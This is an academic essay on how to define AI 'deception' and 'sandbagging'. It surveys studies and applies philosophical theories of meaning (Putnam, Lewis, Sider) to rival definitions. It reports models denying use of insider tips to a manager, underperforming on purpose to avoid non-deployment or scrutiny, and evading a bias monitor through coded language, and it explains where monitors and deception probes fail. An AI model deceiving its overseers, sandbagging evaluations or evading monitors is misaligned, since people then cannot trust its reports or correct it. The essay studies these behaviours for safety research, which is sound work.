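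Behavioural definitions are harder to apply than to state. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) starts from Park and colleagues' definition and uses a second AI model to judge each response. This monitor is given the question, the tested system's written reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. It flags a response only if there is evidence of an attempt to mislead, which excludes ordinary errors and deceptive plans that the system considered but rejected. Although the definition is behavioural, these marking rules require the monitor to judge something very like intention.

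Asad and colleagues tested three open-weight models. On 100 ethical dilemmas, the monitor flagged at most 1% of responses under instructions to give ordinary or correct answers, and between 64% and 100% under instructions to give false ones. On 300 scenarios with conflicting incentives, it flagged between 11% and 57% of responses under neutral instructions, with no request for a falsehood. They call this second kind "emergent" deception, but the monitor's rules count both kinds as deceptive.

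### Deception as an attempt to mislead

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on what they call strategic deception, in which a system systematically *attempts* to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and so may whine when it doesn't need to go out. Of their examples, only the poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, is engaging in strategic deception.

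If the dog goes on whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for language models, in which researchers change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. They discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its bias, or might have picked up a reflex. Under a definition that requires an attempt to mislead, researchers can't classify the model until they find out which.

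More research would settle that case if there is a fact to find. Smith and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, claims about current language models' beliefs and goals may be underdetermined. Even a clear definition based on intention could then leave some cases open.

Intention can be defined without depending on an inner life. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains an account by Ward and colleagues, on which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. The test is whether the agent would be just as content with the alternative if the outcome were going to happen anyway. If a car dealer lies about a car's history only so that the buyer will think it has had one owner, he would be just as content to say nothing to a buyer who was certain to think so already. He therefore intends the buyer's false belief.

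Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a pair of coins to show why outputs are not enough to identify deceit. One coin decides whether a program announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program will trade and not admit it, which looks like deceit, but nothing selected that combination for its effect on anyone. Park and colleagues could probably exclude this case too, since the false reports serve no outcome. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which can come from outside the system.

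Shkolnikov then tested whether models answer differently when they have a chance to mislead someone. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading agent that had acted on a secret tip, and a manager, Amy, asked whether it had received any non-public information. In one version Amy already knew about the tip. When she did not know, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is good evidence that Amy's ignorance affected the answer, although the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

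The evidence that the models were pursuing an objective was weaker. In an exploratory comparison, telling the agent to maximise returns made both models favour denial more, even when denying the tip would forfeit the gains, so they were not simply pursuing the objective in their instructions. The results do give some support to one half of Shkolnikov's definition, sensitivity to whether the recipient could be misled.

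### Known falsehoods

Some researchers study lying instead. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", where a model makes at least one statement that it believes to be false. This definition excludes misleading truths and doesn't depend on an intention to deceive, but applying it requires a way to tell what a model believes. *Telling FIBS* counts a model as believing a fact if, for example, the model predicts its training text well and could not have done so without absorbing that fact.

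Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar honesty test. The lab first asked each model neutral questions to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure to say something else. The honesty score is the percentage of usable cases in which the two answers matched. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 93.53% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.22%. The lab's definition of dishonesty includes an explicit or implicit intent to make a human accept the false statement, but the score does not measure intent.

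A model can contradict what it would have said earlier without lying. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case its answer was sincere. Role-play also causes trouble, because a model playing a character may say false things without trying to fool anyone, as an actor does on stage. When cast as a secret agent reporting to the President in the honesty test, Gemini added descriptions of its own posture and voice, as though it were writing fiction.

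These definitions pick out different behaviour. Somebody who misleads you with a carefully chosen truth is trying to deceive you but says nothing false, while the actor says false things and is not trying to deceive anyone. The dog at the door produces false beliefs regularly, perhaps without trying to. (Whether the different kinds share an internal mechanism is a separate question, which matters for choosing between the definitions.)

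### Sandbagging as a gap in scores

Shanghai AI Lab defines sandbagging as intentional underperformance during evaluation or alignment that obscures a system's true capabilities, often to avoid oversight. Its experiment measured only how accurately a system can lower its score on request. The lab had each system answer 200 multiple-choice questions normally, then told it to aim for each of eight target percentages of correct answers.

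One of the lab's measures is the average distance between the target score and the actual score, counting only targets below the system's normal score. A small average means that the system lowers its score to about the level requested. DeepSeek-V3, which normally scored 80%, missed these targets by an average of 11.33 points. The average miss for QwQ-32b, which normally scored 90%, was 55.75 points.

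This average treats very different behaviour alike. Suppose that a system normally scores 80% and the target is 50%. If it ignores the instruction and scores 80%, it misses by 30 points. If it overdoes things and scores 20%, it also misses by 30. The lab's own additional measure separates the two cases by calculating, for each target:

exp(−|normal score − actual score| ÷ |actual score − target|)

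The system that ignores the instruction scores exp(−0/30) = 1, and the one that overshoots scores exp(−60/30), or about 0.14. The lab averages these scores over the targets and treats higher averages as safer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.11 and QwQ-32b scored 0.81.

The lab concluded that models which follow instructions well are more susceptible to sandbagging, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a later edition, repeats the conclusion. This is hardly surprising, because the testers had instructed the models to score low. For the same reason, the models hid nothing from the testers. The experiment shows which models could sandbag if told to, but not which would do so to avoid oversight.

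### Sandbagging as concealment

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) define sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities. They organised a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which did worse on certain tests unless a password was present. A higher score with the password shows that the model still has the ability. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. An innocent model could score at most 5 points lower than the model it was made from.

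A model that had lost 7 points would have fitted neither description, so the rules excluded such in-between cases. Even so, auditors working from transcripts, prompts and the models' internal activity classified only one of the five models correctly, and they wrongly flagged all three innocent models. When the rules also allowed them to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

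Concealment in this sense need not be intended by anyone. Taylor and colleagues say a developer could cause sandbagging by mistake, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only suppressing it. They also describe their trained models as imperfect stand-ins for systems that underperform strategically.

### Sandbagging as deliberate error

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define sandbagging as deliberate underperformance. They distinguish hiding a dangerous ability in a test from holding back on work that matters for safety, such as a security review, where there may be no baseline score for comparison. The researchers had models search code for flaws and checked whether a model's private reasoning identified a flaw that its answer left out, which would rule out a simple failure to find it.

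Finke and colleagues included a model in which a small classifier flags difficult code, which then automatically gets the verdict "secure". They list it among sandbagging models, but note that it never states an intention to sandbag. It resembles the original Fable arrangement, in which a classifier also triggered worse answers, so their usage somewhat supports the colleague who says that Fable sandbagged.

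Wrong answers alone can show that someone knew the right ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that clinicians use to detect patients who fake poor memory. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 5 or fewer is below one in a million, so someone who scores that low is almost certainly recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A score of 25 could come from ignorance or from careful pretence.

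Unlike such patients, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform, instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B gave option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% under such instructions. A model that picks E regardless of the question is doing badly on purpose in the sense that it is following an instruction to do badly, but it may never have worked out the right answer to any question. "Deliberately wrong" can therefore describe a policy or an individual answer.

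Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, look for the motive in the model's written reasoning. Their sandbagging test has 300 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They multiply the proportion of sandbagging cases that a monitor catches by the proportion of other cases that it clears, so catching 80% and clearing 90% gives a score of 0.72. The score measures how well the reasoning reveals sandbagging, so a model could score highly whether it sandbagged often or rarely.

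A model can also give a wrong answer deliberately without hiding that it is doing so. Smith and colleagues describe a case where a user told Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan.

### Does underperforming on instruction count?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, in the paper that introduced the term "sandbagging" to AI research. In a second study it discusses, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. Nobody told it to answer wrongly, but it did worse than it did without the warning and wrote in its reasoning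 that it needed to underperform.

The second model acted with less direction, but the researchers still supplied the goal and the threat. So a definition that excludes instructed underperformance has to specify what counts as an instruction. This could be only an explicit order to fail, or it could also include any goal in the prompt that makes failure worthwhile.

Researchers' usage mostly favours counting instructed cases as sandbagging, since several of these studies use the word for what a model does when told to do badly. Counting them also makes practical sense, because if a developer secretly tells a model to fail a regulator's test, the regulator gets a misleading result even though the model was only obeying. It seems to matter who gave the instruction, and in particular whether the person reading the score knows about it.

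### Acts and tendencies

"Sandbagging" can refer to an act on a particular occasion ("it is sandbagging now") or to a tendency ("it would sandbag"). A system can have the tendency even while it is performing as well as it can, as Taylor and colleagues' models were whenever the password was present.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski et al., 2026) shows that a measured rate of sandbagging can fall far short of a model's tendency to sandbag. The researchers prompted Kimi K2.6 to act as a system with a hidden goal, then gave it data-analysis questions. In the plain version of the test, it never sandbagged. Another version added a note that the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that the evaluators would treat a high score as a warning sign. Kimi then sandbagged on 43% of the questions, but its reasoning often expressed doubt that the note was true. After further training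 on invented documents that made the note more believable, it sandbagged on 96%.

The 43% was an accurate count of acts, but it would have been a poor estimate of what Kimi would do if it believed that a high score had consequences. For this reason, Haroen and colleagues treat their measurements as lower bounds and say that finding no effect would not show that the tendency is absent. The extra training might also have created some of the tendency it seemed to reveal, as an electro-fink makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. They checked for this with a different model and concluded that the training created at most a minority of the effect, though they could not rule out that it created some.

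Judging an act can also require evidence about tendencies. To decide whether the dog is trying to deceive its owner *now*, we ask what it would do if the owner were sceptical. Ward and colleagues test intention in the same way, by asking what the agent would have preferred if the outcome had been guaranteed.

### Five systems and three definitions

An invented example shows how much can depend on the definition. Five systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on a test that is not labeled as an assessment. They then take an equally difficult test that is clearly labeled as one. Suppose that luck doesn't affect the scores and that we know why each system scored as it did.

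System A deliberately gives wrong answers without being instructed to, and scores 50. System B does the same because its instructions require it. System C scores 62 because the marking confuses it. It has no instruction to underperform and makes no deliberate errors. System D deliberately gets four extra questions wrong without being instructed to, and scores 76. System E scores 80 again.

Here are three possible definitions of sandbagging on the marked test:

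- **G** requires a fall of at least 10 points.
- **I** requires at least one deliberately wrong answer.
- **U** requires any fall that happens without an instruction to underperform.

| System | Marked test | Fall | Deliberate? | Instructed? | G | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 50 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 62 | 18 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
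| D | 76 | 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E | 80 | 0 | No | No | No | No | No |

Each definition counts three of the five systems as sandbagging, so "60% of the systems sandbagged" is true under all of them. But the three systems differ from one definition to the next, and the definitions agree only that A sandbagged and E did not. If A and E are the only clear cases, then G, I and U are all precisifications of "sandbagging". One might object that C is also a clear case, because confusion is plainly not sandbagging, and this would rule out G and U.

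Each definition has a practical drawback. A tester can apply G using only the scores, but it misses D, whose four wrong answers might be the ones that matter most. Definition I includes D, but a tester can apply it only by finding out which errors were deliberate. U excludes B because B obeyed an instruction, even if B's developer gave that instruction to fool the tester. U would also be unworkable with real scores. If a system has an 80% chance of getting each question right on two separate tests of 100 questions, it will do worse on the second nearly half the time by luck alone. Luck would produce a fall of 10 points or more only about one time in twenty.

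All three definitions are about acts, since they classify what each system did on one marked test. To define a tendency, we would also have to choose the range of circumstances and the other parameters of a disposition. E did its best on this test, but it might underperform if it expected a high score to lead to retraining. B might underperform only when instructed to, and whether it "would sandbag" then depends on whether the range includes situations with such instructions and how much weight we give them.

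## Choosing the best candidate by use and naturalness

The definitions G, I and U agree about two of the five invented systems and disagree about the other three. Looking more closely at how people use "sandbagging" may not be enough to choose between them. Around 1980, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no word, including "London", would have a determinate meaning if use alone fixed meaning.

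### Why use is not enough

Putnam treats everything speakers do to give their words meaning as a theory, that is, a set of sentences they accept. A model of the theory assigns something in the world to each name and predicate so that all the sentences are true. A consistent theory has many models, and some of them are bizarre.

We can build a bizarre interpretation by making "London" refer to Sydney and "Sydney" refer to London. We also make "is in England" apply to Sydney and not to London, and otherwise to the same things as before. "London is in England" is still true, because "London" now refers to Sydney and the predicate now applies to Sydney. If we adjust every other predicate to match, every sentence in the language keeps its truth value. So a complete list of the sentences people accept would not show that "London" refers to London.

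Announcing that "London" refers to the city on the Thames doesn't exclude this model. The announcement only adds another sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret "refers" and "on the Thames" along with everything else. New conventions about what words mean can be reinterpreted in the same way.

Sud (2018), in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, points out that "mountain" plainly applies to hunks of rock and not to numbers, and that a theory of meaning has to explain why. Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, concludes that facts outside our behaviour must help to fix meaning. He follows Lewis in thinking that more natural candidates are better suited to be what a word means.

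### Measuring naturalness

According to Lewis, a few properties, such as mass, charge and spin, are perfectly natural. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Being a hydrogen atom has a fairly short definition, roughly that an electron orbits a proton, while being a cat would need a very long one.

Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows how naturalness helps. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so our past applications of "green" fit both properties. But the definition of "grue" mentions two colours and a date, so green is the more natural property and is what "green" means. The bizarre reading of "is in England" is also a worse candidate, because its definition has to mention the swap.

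Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, gives a reason to prefer natural meanings that goes beyond the need to answer Putnam, by comparing theories of meaning with theories in physics. Suppose two physical theories fit everything that ever happens, but one has an extra law about what atoms would do if they travelled faster than light. We prefer the theory without the extra law because it is simpler. We can't measure simplicity just by counting laws, though, because somebody could invent a predicate "P" that means "is such that the longer theory is true" and replace the whole theory with the single law "Something is P". To rule out this trick, we have to compare theories after spelling them out in natural terms. If a theory of what people's words mean is a theory like any other, we should judge it in the same way, and it will be simpler if it gives words natural meanings.

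Sider sums up the resulting view as "meaning is determined by use plus eligibility", where eligibility is naturalness. Fit with use and naturalness both come in degrees, and under this best-candidate test, a word means the candidate that combines them best.

### Gold and fool's gold

Naturalness can outweigh a small difference in fit with use, as well as break ties. Sider imagines a community that has never distinguished gold from fool's gold, a yellow mineral made of iron and sulphur, and calls both "gold". Suppose they use the word a thousand times in a year, and ten of those times they are pointing at fool's gold. The property of being gold or fool's gold fits all thousand uses, while the property of being gold fits only 990. But being gold is the more natural property, because gold is an element and the wider property just joins two unrelated substances that look alike. Sider finds it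 plausible, especially if the community rarely comes across fool's gold, that their word means gold, which would make those ten uses mistakes.

He adds that this community's word for gold has the same *meaning* as ours, although their *concept* of gold is different because they have different habits of thought about it. Similarly, two laboratories could use different working definitions of "sandbagging" and still be talking about the same property, if one candidate were natural enough. They would then have a real disagreement about that property, which further research might resolve.

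### An argument that there is no fact of the matter

Sider also uses the test to show when a dispute has no answer. Suppose that two theories conflict over some word. His argument has five premises:

1. The word has several candidate meanings, corresponding to the conflicting theories.
2. None of these candidates fits use better than the rest.
3. None of them is more natural than the rest.
4. No other candidate combines fit with use and naturalness as well as these do.
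5. Use plus naturalness determines what a word means.

If all five are true, the word is indeterminate between the candidates, and there is no fact of the matter about which theory is correct.

The candidates have to be reasonably strong, because there are properties of every sort, and most would make nearly everything we say with the word false. The argument also needs all of its premises. For example, a dispute over "gold" survives a near tie on use because the premise about naturalness is false.

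### Personal identity

Sider's main example is the question of what makes somebody the same person over time. Bodily theorists think you go where your body goes, and psychological theorists think you go where your mental life goes. Sider tentatively argues that neither is right.

Whether both candidates exist depends on what people are. On one theory, a person is spread out in time as a road is in space, and consists of many short-lived temporal parts. Some collections of these parts follow a body, and others follow a mind. Both kinds of collection exist on this theory, so the only question is which kind we call a "person". If each of us is a single indivisible soul, there may be only one serious candidate, the one that follows the soul, in which case the argument's first premise is false.

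Our use of words doesn't seem to favour either theory. When somebody dies, we say "Grandpa is gone", but we also say "There's Grandpa, there in the casket". Imaginary cases don't help much either. In one by Bernard Williams, scientists transfer A's memories to B's body and then torture A's body. If you imagine being A and waking up in B's body, you may feel lucky to have escaped. But suppose somebody tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, after losing all your memories and acquiring someone else's. You would probably still be afraid, although this is the same procedure. Sider thinks we have two concepts of a persisting person and switch between them.

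He compares bodily and psychological continuity to Victorian and Tudor houses. Physics deals with neither kind of house, and it would be odd to insist that one is a more natural kind than the other. The two candidates likewise seem equally natural.

A third candidate might do better than both. On a disjunctive theory, people are identical if they are bodily *or* psychologically continuous, which agrees with every intuition that somebody has survived. Sider rejects this theory because a disjunctive property is slightly less natural than either of its parts, and because the theory conflicts with our intuitions about who has *not* survived. When we fear tomorrow's torture, we think that the victim will be A and that the person in B's body will not be A. The disjunctive theory is inconsistent with the second belief.

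Accepting all three definitions at once to end the dispute over "sandbagging" runs into the same problem. If a system sandbags whenever it meets definition G, I or U, then four of the five systems sandbagged, including the confused one, which definition I rightly excludes, and the one that was only following instructions, which definition U excludes.

Sider adds in a note that his argument may hold even if one candidate fits use slightly better. If meaning is a matter of degree, a word might still be partially indeterminate when one candidate is only very slightly better than another. Someone defining a word should therefore be slow to conclude from a small difference that the better candidate is what the word meant all along.

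He also warns against inferring indeterminacy from disagreement alone. An impasse in physics doesn't show that electrons have no definite behaviour, and in ethics, new cases and distinctions keep changing which theory looks best. He thinks the debate about personal identity is different because its main puzzles have hardly changed in hundreds of years. AI researchers have been arguing about sandbagging for only a few years, so their failure to agree is much weaker evidence of indeterminacy.

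### When a natural candidate breaks the tie

According to *Against Vague Existence* (Sider 2003), a word is vague only if several candidate meanings, called its precisifications, fit its use equally well and are equally natural. If one candidate fits use well and is far more natural than the others, the word means that candidate. It then has no precisifications, so it isn't vague.

This requires that the best candidate be highly natural and fit use quite well, and that no other natural candidate fit use to any significant degree. These conditions are demanding, but "gold" probably meets them. Sider thinks that "exists" does too, when we use it without restriction.

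Sud finds a gap in this reasoning. "Mount Kilimanjaro" might name any of many overlapping hunks of rock that differ only by a few stones at the edges. Only one mountain is there, and the name refers to it, but it may still be unclear which hunk is the mountain. Similarly, exactly one of several similar properties might be perfectly natural while it is unclear which one, because "perfectly natural" is itself vague. A word that refers to the natural one would then still be indeterminate. So naturalness settles what a word means only if it is clear which candidate is the most natural.

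### Testing the definitions of "sandbagging"

Candidate G counts any fall of at least 10 points, candidate I requires at least one deliberately wrong answer, and candidate U counts any fall without an instruction to underperform. Candidate I fits usage best. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance and distinguishes it from ordinary failure, whereas G and U can both count a confused system as sandbagging. The paper also recognises "developer-induced" sandbagging, which includes cases where someone instructs a model to do badly, and U excludes those cases. Most usage supports I, although Taylor and colleagues allow that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident.

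G is also unlikely to be the most natural candidate. A fall of 10 points doesn't seem to differ in kind from a fall of 9. U groups confused systems with scheming ones only because nobody told either to fail.

This doesn't yet show that "sandbagging" means I, because of the premise about other candidates. Three close relatives of I fit use about equally well:

- The system recognises the right answer to a question and gives a different one.
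- The system follows a policy of doing badly, whether or not it works out any right answers, as the models that favoured option E may have done.
- The system does badly because somebody intended it to and built this in, as Anthropic did with Fable.

We could also add to I the condition that nobody instructed the system to underperform. This version counts deliberate errors but not confused ones, so it is a much stronger rival than U. The table lists what would favour each definition.

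| Definition | Evidence from speakers | Evidence from inside the systems |
|---|---|---|
| G | They still say "sandbagging" after learning that confusion caused the fall | Large falls have one mechanism, whatever led to them |
| I | They drop the word if no error was deliberate, but keep it if there was an instruction | One mechanism produces deliberate errors, with or without an instruction, and is missing in confusion |
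| I, without an instruction | They drop the word on learning that the system obeyed an instruction | Uninstructed deliberate errors have a mechanism that instructed ones lack |

Evidence from speakers is fairly easy to collect. We can describe a case, reveal one more fact, and see whether people change their minds. Sider counts reactions to imaginary cases as part of use, so people's answers would be direct evidence about the meaning. Evidence from inside the systems is harder to get, but researchers have begun to look for it, mostly by studying deception in general.

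### Do different kinds of deception share an internal basis?

A language model's internal state at each step of processing text is a long list of numbers. Researchers look for a direction in which these states differ between honest and deceptive responses. A probe is a simple classifier that scores new responses, often by how far their internal states extend along such a direction. If a probe trained on one kind of deception also detects another, the two kinds probably have something in common in the model's internal states.

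*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared prompts that told Llama-3.1-70B to deceive with prompts that only gave it an incentive to. The directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication had a cosine of 0.52, where identical directions would have a cosine of 1 and random ones about 0.01. A probe trained on uninstructed deception classified instructed cases with 98% accuracy. Adding the instructed direction to the model's internal state raised its average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100 on prompts that hadn't asked it to fabricate.

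This is good evidence of a shared component, and it favours definitions that don't depend on whether the behaviour was instructed. But the two directions are far from identical, since a cosine of 0.52 corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees. In the task of distinguishing fabrication, omission and honesty, a probe trained on instructed cases correctly classified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications. The experiment also covered only one model.

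*Rift* (2026) reports wider sharing. Its probes transferred between model families, between languages, and between lies told in role-play and those told in a bluffing game. However, the models were all small and were instructed to lie in every case.

Other results point towards several kinds of deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guesswork). In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions scored 1.00 on more questions of that kind. The same probe scored 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own apparent beliefs, so it usually scored the honest response as more deceptive. Kumar had planned to include sandbagging but dropped it because the models seldom complied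 when told to fail.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared general and specialised probes on ten collections of examples. A standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each collection after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On sandbagging, the score rose from 0.518 to 0.657, and prompts about concealment worked especially well. The paper recommends that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes for those.

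Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes can transfer poorly even when a shared direction exists. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types, such as empirical and ethical ones. Each probe worked on the other types but did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Yet a probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them, so some general direction exists. When they pushed the model along different directions, the specialised ones made it more confident in correct answers, while the general one made it slightly worse.

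So whether deception is one natural kind in these models may depend on what we ask of a natural kind. If a common signal is enough, there may be one. If the kind also has to explain the model's behaviour, the specialised directions look like better candidates. (Even a perfect result would concern these models only, and people also call each other deceptive.)

It is also unclear what the probes detect. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive in Kumar's data, the models had answered correctly despite instructions to lie. The probes rated these correct answers just as deceptive as the lies. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports a similar result for a direction that separates lying from honesty. If these directions track an attempt to deceive, that would favour defining deception by the attempt rather than by the false belief it produces. But they may only track whether the prompt asks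 for lies.

Wording can also skew a probe's results. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a direction, derived from having a model play honest and deceptive characters, that scored only 0.148 on one type of lie. It was replaced with a direction derived by writing the same denial into the model's reply to every question, which kept the wording constant while the model's knowledge of the answer varied. The new direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third.

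The most direct evidence on sandbagging comes from Niyigaba and colleagues. They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, and linked the quarter of pairs whose activity was most strongly related. They then sorted the heads into groups by four methods. In all four models and with every method, the heads had fewer links within their own groups when the model was sandbagging. The decreases ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly.

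The lost links could be a sign of the mechanism that definition I requires. But the comparison was between models prompted to sandbag and models answering honestly, with no confused models. Choosing between the definitions would require the same measurements on a confused model and on one that deliberately underperforms without being told to. If the links dropped in both deliberate cases but not in the confused one, there would be a strong case for definition I as the natural candidate.

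### Objections to the test

Sider doesn't say how much weight to give use relative to naturalness. He calls this an important matter that he won't discuss. The table uses invented scores to show when the weighting matters. "Policy" and "answer" are two of the relatives of I. Under "policy", the system has a policy of doing badly, and under "answer", it recognises each answer it avoids.

| Word | Candidate | Fit with use | Naturalness | Total if use has 40% of the weight | Total if use has 60% |
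|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gold" | Gold | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| "Gold" | Gold or fool's gold | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| "Sandbagging" | Policy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| "Sandbagging" | Answer | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Gold wins unless use gets more than about 98% of the weight, so we don't need to know the exact weight. The two readings of "sandbagging" swap ranks when use gets 50% of the weight. If a candidate does better on both use and naturalness, as candidate I seems to do against candidate G, it wins whatever the weights.

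Williams considers two replies to a similar worry about choosing the best theory. One is that a theory is best only relative to some way of balancing its virtues, with the hope that all sensible ways give much the same result. The other is that there is an objectively correct balance. It is more cautious to call a meaning determinate only if it ranks first on every sensible weighting. This leaves "sensible" vague, but that seems tolerable when the best candidate is as far ahead of the others as it is for gold.

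Another difficulty is that naturalness can be measured in different ways, which can rank the candidates differently. Drobňák (2018), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, discusses Brian Weatherson's proposal that the more natural candidate is the one we need less evidence to form beliefs about, not the one with the shorter definition. For example, the compounds vanillin and ethylvanillin both taste of vanilla. If we go by taste, "vanilla essence" most naturally covers both, but if we go by chemistry, which a baker has no reason to care about, each compound is a more natural kind than the pair.

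"Sandbagging" may be like vanilla essence, because a regulator who has only scores needs much less evidence to apply G than to apply I. G could therefore count as more natural on Weatherson's measure and less natural on Lewis's. Drobňák also notes that Lewis's measure doesn't let practical considerations settle a meaning, though someone might think they sometimes do. Lewis's measure also relies on definitions in terms of mass, charge and spin. Nobody can write out such a definition of "human" or "selfish", and Williams regards the assumption that these definitions always exist as the biggest worry for the view. In practice, people who use the test judge naturalness by looking for a common cause or mechanism, as the studies of deception do.

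Some critics say the test gives too much weight to naturalness. In an example by Wolfgang Schwarz, a community eats only root vegetables and one rare mushroom, and has a word for both that works much like our "food". Root vegetables alone form a more natural category, but the word surely covers the mushroom. Drobňák argues that the test even assigns the wrong meaning to "grue". Until the chosen date, speakers apply "grue" only to green things. Green therefore fits their use equally well and is more natural, so by the test "grue" should mean green.

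The objection about "grue" seems to rest on too narrow a view of use. Philosophers who use the word have defined it explicitly and would refuse to apply it to a green emerald that nobody examined in time, so green fits their use much less well than grue does. Schwarz's example is harder to answer because it looks similar to the gold example. Perhaps the difference is that people who talk about gold want to pick out a particular substance, whatever it turns out to be, while people who talk about food want to know what they can eat. If that is right, naturalness matters more for some words than for others, and use determines how much. We would then have to ask whether people who say "sandbagging" are interested in a kind of process inside a system or in whether a test result is misleading.

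It is also doubtful that Lewis held this theory. Drobňák reports that Schwarz and Weatherson read him as using naturalness mainly to settle what people *believe*. On this reading, those beliefs then help to establish the conventions of people's language, which fix what their words mean. Sud adds that even Lewis's simplest version assigns meanings to all the words of a language together, not to each word separately. Sider's version could still be true, but he can't rely on Lewis's authority for it.

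### Causes and informed dispositions

Causal connections might also supplement use. On causal theories, which Michael Devitt has defended, a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection to its users. "Gold" would then mean gold because people have mostly been handling gold when they used the word. Sider says that much of his own argument would also work on a causal theory.

Causal theories work best for words for ordinary objects, since it is hard to see what causal connection could give "and" or "very" its meaning. Even for ordinary objects, the causes may not be specific enough. Whenever a horse causes somebody to say "horse", its surface does too, so causation alone doesn't determine which of them the word refers to. We could also require a theory to fit how people use the word, since they say that horses have internal organs, which a surface doesn't have. But Williams objects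 that if we simply add one requirement to the other, we need to explain why meaning depends on both. We can't answer that speakers intend their words to work that way without assuming that their words for causes already have meanings.

The causal theory has the same trouble with "sandbagging" as with "horse". In a pool hall, a player's effort to lose and the low score both help cause people to use the word.

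Another theory tries to explain meaning using only facts about speakers, without appealing to naturalness. In a simple version, a word means whatever we are disposed to apply it to. This makes mistakes almost impossible, because if people are disposed to call fool's gold "gold", then their word covers it. Johnson and Nado avoid this by appealing to what we would be disposed to say if we had all the relevant information, meaning that nothing more we could learn would change how we apply the word. If the community would stop calling fool's gold "gold" after learning some chemistry, then their word never applied to it. Naturalness gives the same answer.

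But what we would say with full information may depend on the order in which we learn the facts. Henry Jackman gives the example of zebras. Around 1820, naturalists named a type found in Kenya "Grant's zebra", and a few years later they named a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi River and shade into each other, and classified both as races of one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. It isn't clear which of these two uses fits what the name meant in 1820.

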